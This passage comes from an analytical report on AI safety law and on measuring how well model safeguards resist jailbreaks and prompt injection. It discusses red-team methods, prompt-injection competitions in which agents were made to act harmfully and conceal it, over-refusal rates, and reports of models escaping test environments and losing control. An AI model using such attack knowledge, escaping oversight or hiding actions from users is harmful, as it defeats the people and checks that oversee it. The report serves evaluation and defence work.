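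This is a reasonable answer for cyber offence, because the description of tier 3 closely resembles the definition of a "critical" rating and a reader can work out the missing tier. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) notes that Astra's documentation does discuss human control and describes a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. The Midas Project argues that without a tier, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those safeguards are the ones its framework calls for.

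The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to less than the accusation suggests. It requires tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", gives no tier table for manipulation, and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It commits the company to publishing "details" of its assessments at launch, but not to publishing a tier for each model.

The statute is stricter, requiring large developers to summarise the assessments they made under their framework and the results. In the same document, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms and reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. If it did this for Astra, the transparency report should have summarised the outcome. Otherwise, it would have to explain why a tier was inappropriate or impracticable for a model it released less than two months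 after disclosing that its models had escaped a test environment. The Midas Project seems to have the better argument on loss of control but a weak one on manipulation, though no court has interpreted either text.

In February, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model to reach the framework's "high" cyber threshold. The Midas Project said that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that the company conceded its framework was "ambiguous" on this point. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's analysis for the Midas Project, adds that OpenAI said it had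 no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, which means the company could not properly check whether the safeguards were required.

### When firms write the rules they must follow

These disputes show that SB 53 gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments, which works against the law's purpose. A company that promises a precise test and publishes a precise result can be caught breaking the promise and fined. Phrases such as "where appropriate" make a breach much harder to prove, so a company's lawyers would normally advise using them.

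According to Gallagher, Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to particular capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She adds that in February 2026 Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher's employer campaigns for stricter rules, and she reads the compliance framework as a critic, but the arrangement is legal. The law lets a company weaken even its binding framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Safety frameworks were already weak in 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 12 of them a median score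 of 18%.

The defence of this approach is that legislators don't yet know what the right rules are. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the evidence, and public bodies checking their claims. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. This defence has some merit. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the system cards with, and the missing loss-of-control rating might have gone unnoticed.

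But the argument shows only that legislators should not write the technical rules, which leaves open who should. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a private expert board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision, and no company drafts the rules for its own audit. An equivalent board for AI could decide in advance, for example, whether a developer has to publish a tier for each category. It would also give auditors a firmer standard to check against.

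Five days before Fortune's report, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The laws create a public register of auditors and a voluntary state credential, and set rules on auditors' independence. However, they don't require any developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

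The state has also taken legal action against OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack, not the missing tiers. The Attorney General served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued it on 16 November. The suit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and the surrender of profits. A ruling may therefore leave open whether SB 53 requires a developer to publish its tiers.

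The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the Attorney General. If the state's account is right, even an investigator with subpoena power could not establish how testing had gone, and readers of system cards could not have done so either.

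### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some test material private. They can train a model on published tests, attackers can exploit published weaknesses, and some of the evidence is commercially sensitive. But that doesn't mean they should withhold everything about a test.

If the retailer's 59 simulated attacks were online, a new model might have seen them in training and would resist them without being any better at resisting others. This is a good reason to withhold the attacks, but not their number, the scoring rule or the score. It is also a reason to hide the attacks from whoever trains the model. If a developer writes its own tests, keeping them from the public doesn't stop it from training on them. Testers can publish a set of questions once they have replaced it, so that outsiders can judge how hard the test was.

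Published weaknesses pose a more immediate danger. A prompt that reliably got refunds from the assistant would cost the retailer money on the day it was published. In ordinary software, researchers usually tell the maker privately and publish after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days. Delay works less well for AI models, because developers can't always remove a weakness with a patch and the same prompt may work on several companies' models. The finder might have to warn all of those companies and wait longer.

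Operators need to know how often attacks succeed, and that overall rate is much less useful to an attacker than the prompts used. A retailer that doesn't know one attack in 20 succeeds has little reason to enforce its refund limit in code. SB 53 treats incident reports similarly. It exempts them from public records requests, because the legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response, but it requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027.

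Commercial sensitivity is the hardest reason for withholding information to assess from outside, because the company that wants to withhold it usually decides whether it is sensitive. Details of a training method could help a competitor, but a bad test score mainly reduces sales, which does not justify hiding it from potential buyers. SB 53 allows a developer to redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Attorney General can later compare the two versions.

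Giving vetted reviewers access addresses all of these concerns, because the reviewers see the questions, weaknesses and trade secrets while the public sees the conclusions. How well this works depends on how much the reviewers may publish. For instance, when the evaluator METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

None of these reasons applies to risk tiers. Publishing a "tier 2" rating for loss of control would not reveal any test questions or working attacks. A competitor might learn roughly how capable the model is, but it could learn more by using the model. OpenAI already publishes similar ratings for cyber risk.

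## How to measure whether a safeguard works

A published score is useful only if the test behind it was sound. To test its refund assistant, the furniture retailer has to decide what counts as harm, what kind of attacker to imitate, which attacks to try, how to judge the outcomes and how much uncertainty to report. It also has to count the honest customers the safeguard turns away. AI companies make the same decisions when they test whether a model's safeguards stop people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

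### Defining the harm and the attacker

The harm has to be specific enough that two testers would agree on whether it occurred. For the retailer, it is a refund that the payment system issues in breach of the returns policy. Harm is harder to define for a general-purpose model, because the same answer about a software flaw can help an intruder or the engineer repairing it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms that the model's safety classifiers, AI programs that screen for dangerous use, should and should not prevent. A tester who gets an answer on a subject the classifiers are not meant to block then knows that no safeguard has failed.

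Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. The set has 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Two outside specialists rated each request in half of the set on whether it made scientific sense and whether it had an innocent use. The specialists agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have industrial uses.

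The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Most of the figures below therefore measure how well safeguards hold, not how much danger follows when they fail.

The attacker's skill can greatly change the result. Timm and colleagues tested each model with 1,000 attacks that a program made by combining known techniques at random, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal in at least one domain. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46.2%. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak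 against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

People also differ in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several layers of defence. If the retailer recruited its simulated attackers from a neighbouring office, the test would probably make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

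Access means what the attacker can see and change. A fraudster sees only the assistant's replies, whereas official testers often see much more. OpenAI gave the UK institute's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. Such access normally helps testers find weaknesses sooner than an outsider would.

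The budget is the number of attempts, hours or dollars the attacker can spend. The retailer's rewritten requirement allows each attacker 20 chats. A group that wanted help with a weapon might spend months trying, so a test that stopped after an afternoon would reveal little about the group's chances of succeeding.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every system. It is inexpensive to run, anyone with the list can repeat it, and the scores are comparable across systems. But the scores depend heavily on where the list came from. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a wider gap for severe biological requests, with 98.2% for Astra compared with 10.3% for Sol.

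Those comparisons exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker programs instructed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had learned more than the particular attacks in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker program that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also tested the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the results cover only one layer of the defence.

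An adaptive attacker reads each reply and changes approach, as a fraudster would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences that scored well against fixed attacks mostly failed against adaptive ones. For two of these defences, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their test because a separate search against each model would have cost too much. They present the test as a minimum standard, so a model that fails has poor safeguards, but a model that passes may still be weak. GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood all 1,500 of their attacks in July 2026, is probably an example of a weak model that passes. Before its launch, experts at the UK institute who could adapt their attacks found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic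 Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks that the institute reported, so the July result may partly reflect those repairs.

### Judging the outcomes

A retailer can check its payment records for harm, but when the harm is a piece of text, another AI model usually judges it. Timm and colleagues used three automated judges. One scored how far the reply complied, another whether it addressed the request, and the third how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a successful attack only if it passed all three.

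To check the judges, members of the team labelled 600 replies. They then reviewed the 84 replies where the human and judge labels differed, without knowing which label was which, and changed 18 of the human labels. Measured against the corrected labels, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11% in cyber.

Errors of this size matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose 1% of attacks truly succeed. Judges with these error rates would catch about three quarters of the successes (0.76% of all attacks) and wrongly count another 2.28% of attacks as successes. The tester would record a success rate of about 3%, and three out of four recorded successes would be mistakes. A person should therefore read every recorded success, which is feasible because there are few of them. Missed successes are harder to correct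 because they are among thousands of replies that nobody rereads.

The check is also less informative about the best-defended models. It included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none contained a successful attack, so the share of successful attacks that the judges would miss on such models is unknown.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to bypass a safeguard and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the probability of all 300 attempts failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher rate, 300 straight failures would be even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

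If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 2.996/*n*.

Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. If the true rate is 1%, someone with 100 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The table gives the chance of at least one success if the true rate equals the bound.

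| Clean attempts by the tester | 95% upper bound | Attacker with 100 tries | Attacker with 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A tester who wants to hold an attacker's chance of success to 5% has to make about 60 times as many attempts as the attacker can. The retailer's rewritten requirement follows this rule by giving 59 simulated attackers 20 chats each, for a total of 1,180 chats, or 59 times one attacker's limit.

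If one of the 300 attempts gets through, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 1.6%, and the tester needs 473 attempts in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 1%. The old count can't carry over after the weakness is repaired, because the repaired assistant is a different version. If the judges miss 23.6% of successes, the tester needs about 393 attempts with no recorded successes to support the claim that 300 would otherwise support.

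When successes are more common, the tester can report an interval around the measured rate. For Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on the cyber prompts, OpenAI gives a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 87.5%, with an interval of 83.8% to 90.5%, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. These intervals account only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for attackers who behave differently from the prompts or for a model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual.

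### Why real attempts are not independent

The arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Suppose that one attack idea in 100 always beats a safeguard and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one idea at random and tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting through. One who picks at random from all 100 ideas before each attempt has a 63% chance, and one who has read about the working idea online gets through on the first attempt.

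Real attackers mostly drop what fails, build on what nearly worked and share what succeeds. They also choose their targets, so they may never attack the well-defended functions that raise a system's average score.

Testers' attempts can also be dependent. When many of them are variations on one idea, a run without successes looks like stronger evidence than it is. The 1,500 attacks that Timm and colleagues ran were all built on 23 basic strategies. If the attacks were fully independent, no successes in 1,500 would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.2%. If only the basic strategy mattered, the bound would be about 12%, as for 23 attempts. The right figure lies between the two, but nobody can calculate it from a run without successes.

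### What public competitions have found

Public competitions come closer to real attacks, because many people take part and each can learn from the agent's last reply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked AI agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and tried to make the agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The organisers hid the models' names. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and human experts heard appeals.

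Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the average attack success rate in the paper is 12.7%, probably because it is calculated per user session, and one session can contain several attempts. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, and participants achieved every type of violation they were asked to attempt.

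The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per target, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of targets, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. An attacker who starts with proven attacks therefore succeeds far more often than the 3.4% average suggests.

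Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a successor competition. This time the attackers could only plant instructions in material such as emails, code files and web pages. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

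The fall from 27.1% for hidden attacks in 2025 to 3.2% is poor evidence of progress, because the second competition used different models, required attacks to leave no sign, and divided successes by all attempts instead of by sessions. Participants also had advantages that most criminals lack, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, but they had only one message in which to trigger it. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the frequency of successful attacks in real use.

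The successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were also concentrated in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. An operator whose use of the model resembles one of those 13 faces a higher attack success rate than the overall 0.5%, and an operator whose use resembles one of the others may face a lower one.

Attempts in the competition partly depended on each other. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. When the organisers took the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models, 44% to 81% worked. Yet total successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A single average success rate therefore describes the participants as a group fairly well, but it would badly underestimate the one who submitted the 63 attacks.

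The retailer also cannot count on a more capable model being harder to attack. According to the UK AI Security Institute, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from the 2025 competition. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, as well as a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. The rounds give developers new attacks to test against. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 rounds. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

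If the 15 attempts were independent and all scenarios equally weak, those figures would mean that the success rate per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or by roughly 70%. Resistance to OpenAI's own automated attacker rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, so successful attacks fell by about 94%. But OpenAI also uses that attacker to train its models, so Gray Swan's figures are the better guide to how Astra would fare against other attackers.

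### Measuring the attacker's effort

A second way to measure a safeguard is by how much effort an attacker needs to break it. The UK AI Security Institute timed an expert red-teamer searching for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two models released six months apart. The first model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours and a newly developed attack, about 40 times the effort. This is clear progress, but the red-teamer broke both models, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of the report. It says the forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

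The seven-hour figure applies to one model and one type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have concentrated on biological weapons, so a retailer would be wrong to assume that the same model resists fraud equally well.

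More recent results also vary with the harm and the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. When four private red-teaming firms tested Astra before its September release, none found a jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one, according to OpenAI, even though they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. This is a good result, but OpenAI does not give the hours the firms spent, so it can't be used to estimate the least time an attacker would need. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks in Astra, which the company says it has mitigated. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

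Evaluators can also express effort in money. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker using their tools and random search would pay about $58 in model fees to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used the rule of three to estimate a cost of more than $14,200. An attacker would probably spend at least that much to find a jailbreak with the kind of attack they tried, if one exists, but might pay far less with a different kind.

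The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, which seems to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests and tests only the promising ones on about 100, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The four models ranked in the same order under every method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

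### When each measure misleads

An attack success rate is misleading when the test attempts don't represent what attackers will do. Adding many attempts by beginners can lower the rate without making the system any safer. A rate per attempt also leaves out how many attempts an attacker can make, which is far higher for a program than for someone typing each attack by hand. If the tester chose attacks that worked on an old model, the rate will exaggerate the improvement in the new one.

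Expert effort is a misleading measure for other reasons. It usually rests on a few people and a few trials, so another team might have needed two hours or 20 where the institute's expert needed seven, and the institute gives no uncertainty interval for its figures. The measurement also stops at the first success. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker needs minutes, unless the developer has noticed and blocked it. High measured effort may also reflect the tester's lack of ideas, as the difference between the random and expert attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests.

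The better measure depends on the harm. The retailer's losses are small, frequent and easy to count, so it needs a success rate for a stated number of attempts, from which it can estimate its monthly losses. For help with a biological weapon, one success may be enough, so it matters more whether attackers would run out of time, money or skill, or attract attention, before they succeeded. Expert effort measures that more directly. A developer could report both with little extra work, since a red team that records its hours has usually recorded its attempts too.

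### The cost to legitimate users

Any evaluation of a safeguard should also measure wrongful refusals, as China's standard does, because a system that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Astra handles dangerous biology requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refuses more harmless ones. On OpenAI's severe biological requests, the share handled safely rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra. Wrongful refusals of harmless biology requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the two models with its own questions, found a larger increase in wrongful refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The extra refusals are probably justified when the risk is a possible weapon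 of mass destruction. But they mostly affect biologists, because OpenAI reports that across its general safety tests Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models did.

Wrongful refusals affect some specialists much more than other users. Security staff often write a small working attack to prove that a software flaw is real before they repair it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% in Daybreak Blue, a version for organisations and people whom OpenAI has vetted. An average over all users would not show that the standard safeguards block nearly all of this work, so testers need to report wrongful refusals separately for the groups most likely to encounter them.

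The retailer's problem is that honest customers greatly outnumber fraudsters. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a new filter stops 90% of the fraudulent requests and 3% of the honest ones. It blocks 90 fraudulent requests and 297 honest ones, so about three out of four requests it blocks are honest.

The retailer can measure this before release by running the filter on past requests that its staff checked and approved. If it blocks none of 300 randomly chosen requests, the rule of three again gives an upper bound of about 1%. A separate sample of honest requests that look suspicious, such as those from customers who have lost a receipt or recently moved, would show which honest customers the filter tends to block. If an employee reviews each blocked request the same day, 297 extra reviews a month may be worthwhile to stop 90 frauds,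 but if the chat simply ends, 297 people a month may lose money that the shop owes them.

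## Why one test is not enough, and when to test again

A test result applies to one version of a system and to the attacks its testers thought of. One test of the furniture retailer's refund assistant would be enough only if testers could find and repair every weakness before release. The strongest theoretical argument that they can't is a proof by Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST. His article, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails (safeguards) can withstand every adversarial prompt. IEEE Security & Privacy published it in May 2026.

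### Vassilev's proof

An organisation that runs a chatbot adopts a policy on which prompts are unacceptable. Vassilev calls a system aligned when it processes acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones, and secure when it withstands attempts to make it do otherwise. He treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the proof establishes the statement. A typical statement is that a certain prompt is unacceptable under the policy.

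The proof relies on there being infinitely many unacceptable prompts. An attacker can lengthen any unacceptable prompt, without changing its harmful content, by putting a harmless request about the weather and then "Ignore this" in front of it. There is therefore no longest unacceptable prompt, so there must be infinitely many.

Vassilev then adapts a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, itself a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. It concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. The argument has six steps:

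1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a search program that goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
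4. This search program is short. Only the number *n* inside it grows, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for an *n* of one million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the search ever stopped, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output *x*, and the statement about *x* would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never stops.
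6. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of computer programs, not about harm. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that would print the request. Also, all the prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy blocks, so the proof never produces one that gets through.

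A system that refuses every prompt shows the gap in the proof. No harmful prompt gets past it, yet all six steps hold for it as they do for any other system. Vassilev's definitions exclude such a system, since an aligned system must process acceptable prompts and a refund assistant that answers nobody does not. But the proof never uses this requirement, even though its conclusion depends on it.

Real models also limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case, but here a perfect filter is possible in principle, because it could check prompts against a finite list of every unacceptable one. Nobody has the resources to compile that list, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

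### Better grounds for the same conclusion

Vassilev's informal argument about language is more persuasive than the proof. Guardrails have to interpret what a prompt means, and attackers can make the meaning uncertain through role play, metaphor, extreme politeness or gradual escalation over many messages. His example is the sentence "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, so a filter has to either turn away legitimate users or risk helping the thief.

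*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate mathematical argument that takes usefulness into account. It shows that for some language models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from benign ones. Such a filter has to let the harmful prompts through or block the benign prompts that look the same. Intuitively, a filter normally has to use less computation than the model it protects, so an attacker can disguise a request in a way that the model has enough computing power to undo but the filter doesn't. The result covers some models, not every product on sale, and only filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with external filters alone, which leaves room for safeguards inside the model.

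Experiments find the same tension on a smaller scale. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) hypothesises that no guardrail system can minimise risk and preserve usefulness at once. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold at which a filter blocks a prompt and found that stricter thresholds led the model to answer fewer harmful prompts but refuse more legitimate ones. This does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a better filter may improve both results.

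Vassilev's conclusion is probably right for a general-purpose chatbot, even though his proof doesn't establish it. Expert testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, keep finding ways around chatbots' safeguards. The conclusion is too strong for a narrow action that ordinary code controls, such as the retailer's refund limit, because rewording a prompt can't change the code.

### What an attack costs

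Even a flawless proof of this kind would show only that a successful attack exists, not how long it would take to find. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find one, and NIST bases its practical interpretation on this point. In its June 2026 announcement of the article, NIST describes an approach that combines red teams constantly looking for new adversarial prompts, continuous updates against whatever they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says in the announcement that the goal is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

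We can't use the theorem to show that this approach works, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite, and if the theorem applied to the old set it applies to the new one. Updating helps only if each repair makes the next weakness harder to find. The UK institute's timings for biological misuse suggest that this can happen. But a repair that blocks one exact wording takes an attacker almost no effort to get around, as the sentence about the weather shows. So after each repair, the red team should try variations on the old attack and record how long the next success takes.

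The attacker's profit also depends on how often an attack works before someone stops it. Suppose a fraudster spends €500 finding a trick that yields €50 per refund, and so needs ten refunds to break even. If the retailer notices and fixes the weakness after five, the fraudster loses €250 and the trick no longer works for anyone else. Fast detection therefore discourages attacks even when the safeguard is imperfect, and repeated testing is one way to detect weaknesses quickly.

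### What changes after a test

In practice, one test is not enough because a system has usually changed six months after passing, and the people trying to defeat it have learned more by then.

The AI company replaces or adjusts the model, and the retailer changes everything around it. A line in the system prompt that makes the assistant friendlier may also make it more willing to grant exceptions. A new tool matters more, because a manipulated assistant that can change bank details can do far more damage than one that can only look up orders. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard, says that small changes may have limited consequences in ordinary software, while a step change in an AI system's parameters can be significant. It therefore calls for more robust regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change.

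Some systems change without any update. The Australian standard points out that a system which learns from use can start to behave differently while its version number stays the same, and it tells agencies to ask the supplier whether theirs does. An assistant that keeps notes about customers, or answers from documents that staff edit, can change similarly even if its model never learns.

Drift also includes changes in the assistant's inputs and surroundings. The retailer may have tested its assistant in spring on customers asking about garden chairs, then in January face thousands of people returning Christmas presents without receipts. If more of them use AI programs to argue for them, the messages will become longer and more persistent. The old test result would be a poor guide to the assistant's behavior even if none of its components had changed.

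Drift is hard to notice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST's centre for AI testing, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that staff held in 2025 with more than 250 participants. According to the papers, correct answers to check against are often late, expensive or missing. Workshop participants said that firms needed to record how a system performed at the start and decide how large a deviation should prompt a review. A firm that stores only a pass or fail from its release test therefore cannot measure how far later results deviate. The retailer should keep each prompt, each reply and the exact configuration.

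### Retesting by calendar and by trigger

A firm can test again at fixed intervals or whenever something happens that could have changed the result. One workshop participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. Rao and colleagues list the choice between the two approaches among the field's open questions, along with which events should count.

Scheduled tests catch changes that nobody announced or noticed, but they can be slow. A fault that appears at a random time lasts, on average, half the interval between tests before the next one could find it. That is about 45 days for quarterly tests and 12 hours for nightly ones. The fault in Meta's account recovery lasted 44 days, so a quarterly test would have had only about an even chance of falling within that period.

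A test set off by a change can run before customers ever meet the new version. Its weakness is that someone has to know about the change and recognise that it matters. ETSI's standard only recommends a new test after a major update, which also leaves the firm to decide what "major" means. A written list of triggers removes some of that discretion, and the retailer's might look like this:

| What changed | Example | What to run |
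|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | The AI company retires the current model | All old tests, plus a new adversarial test |
| System prompt or filters | Staff add rules for the winter sale | All old tests, including honest requests |
| Tools, data or permissions | The assistant can now change bank details | A new threat model, then tests of the new action |
| Known attacks | A researcher publishes a new jailbreak | The jailbreak and variations on it |
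| Users or uses | The shop opens in Poland | Attacks and honest requests in Polish |
| Results in use | Refunds rise without explanation | The suspicious cases, then similar ones |
| The test itself | The tester adopts a new AI judge | The new judge on old replies that people have labelled |

The last row is easy to forget. If the judge becomes stricter, the recorded failure rate rises even though the assistant hasn't changed, and a more lenient judge can hide a real decline in its performance.

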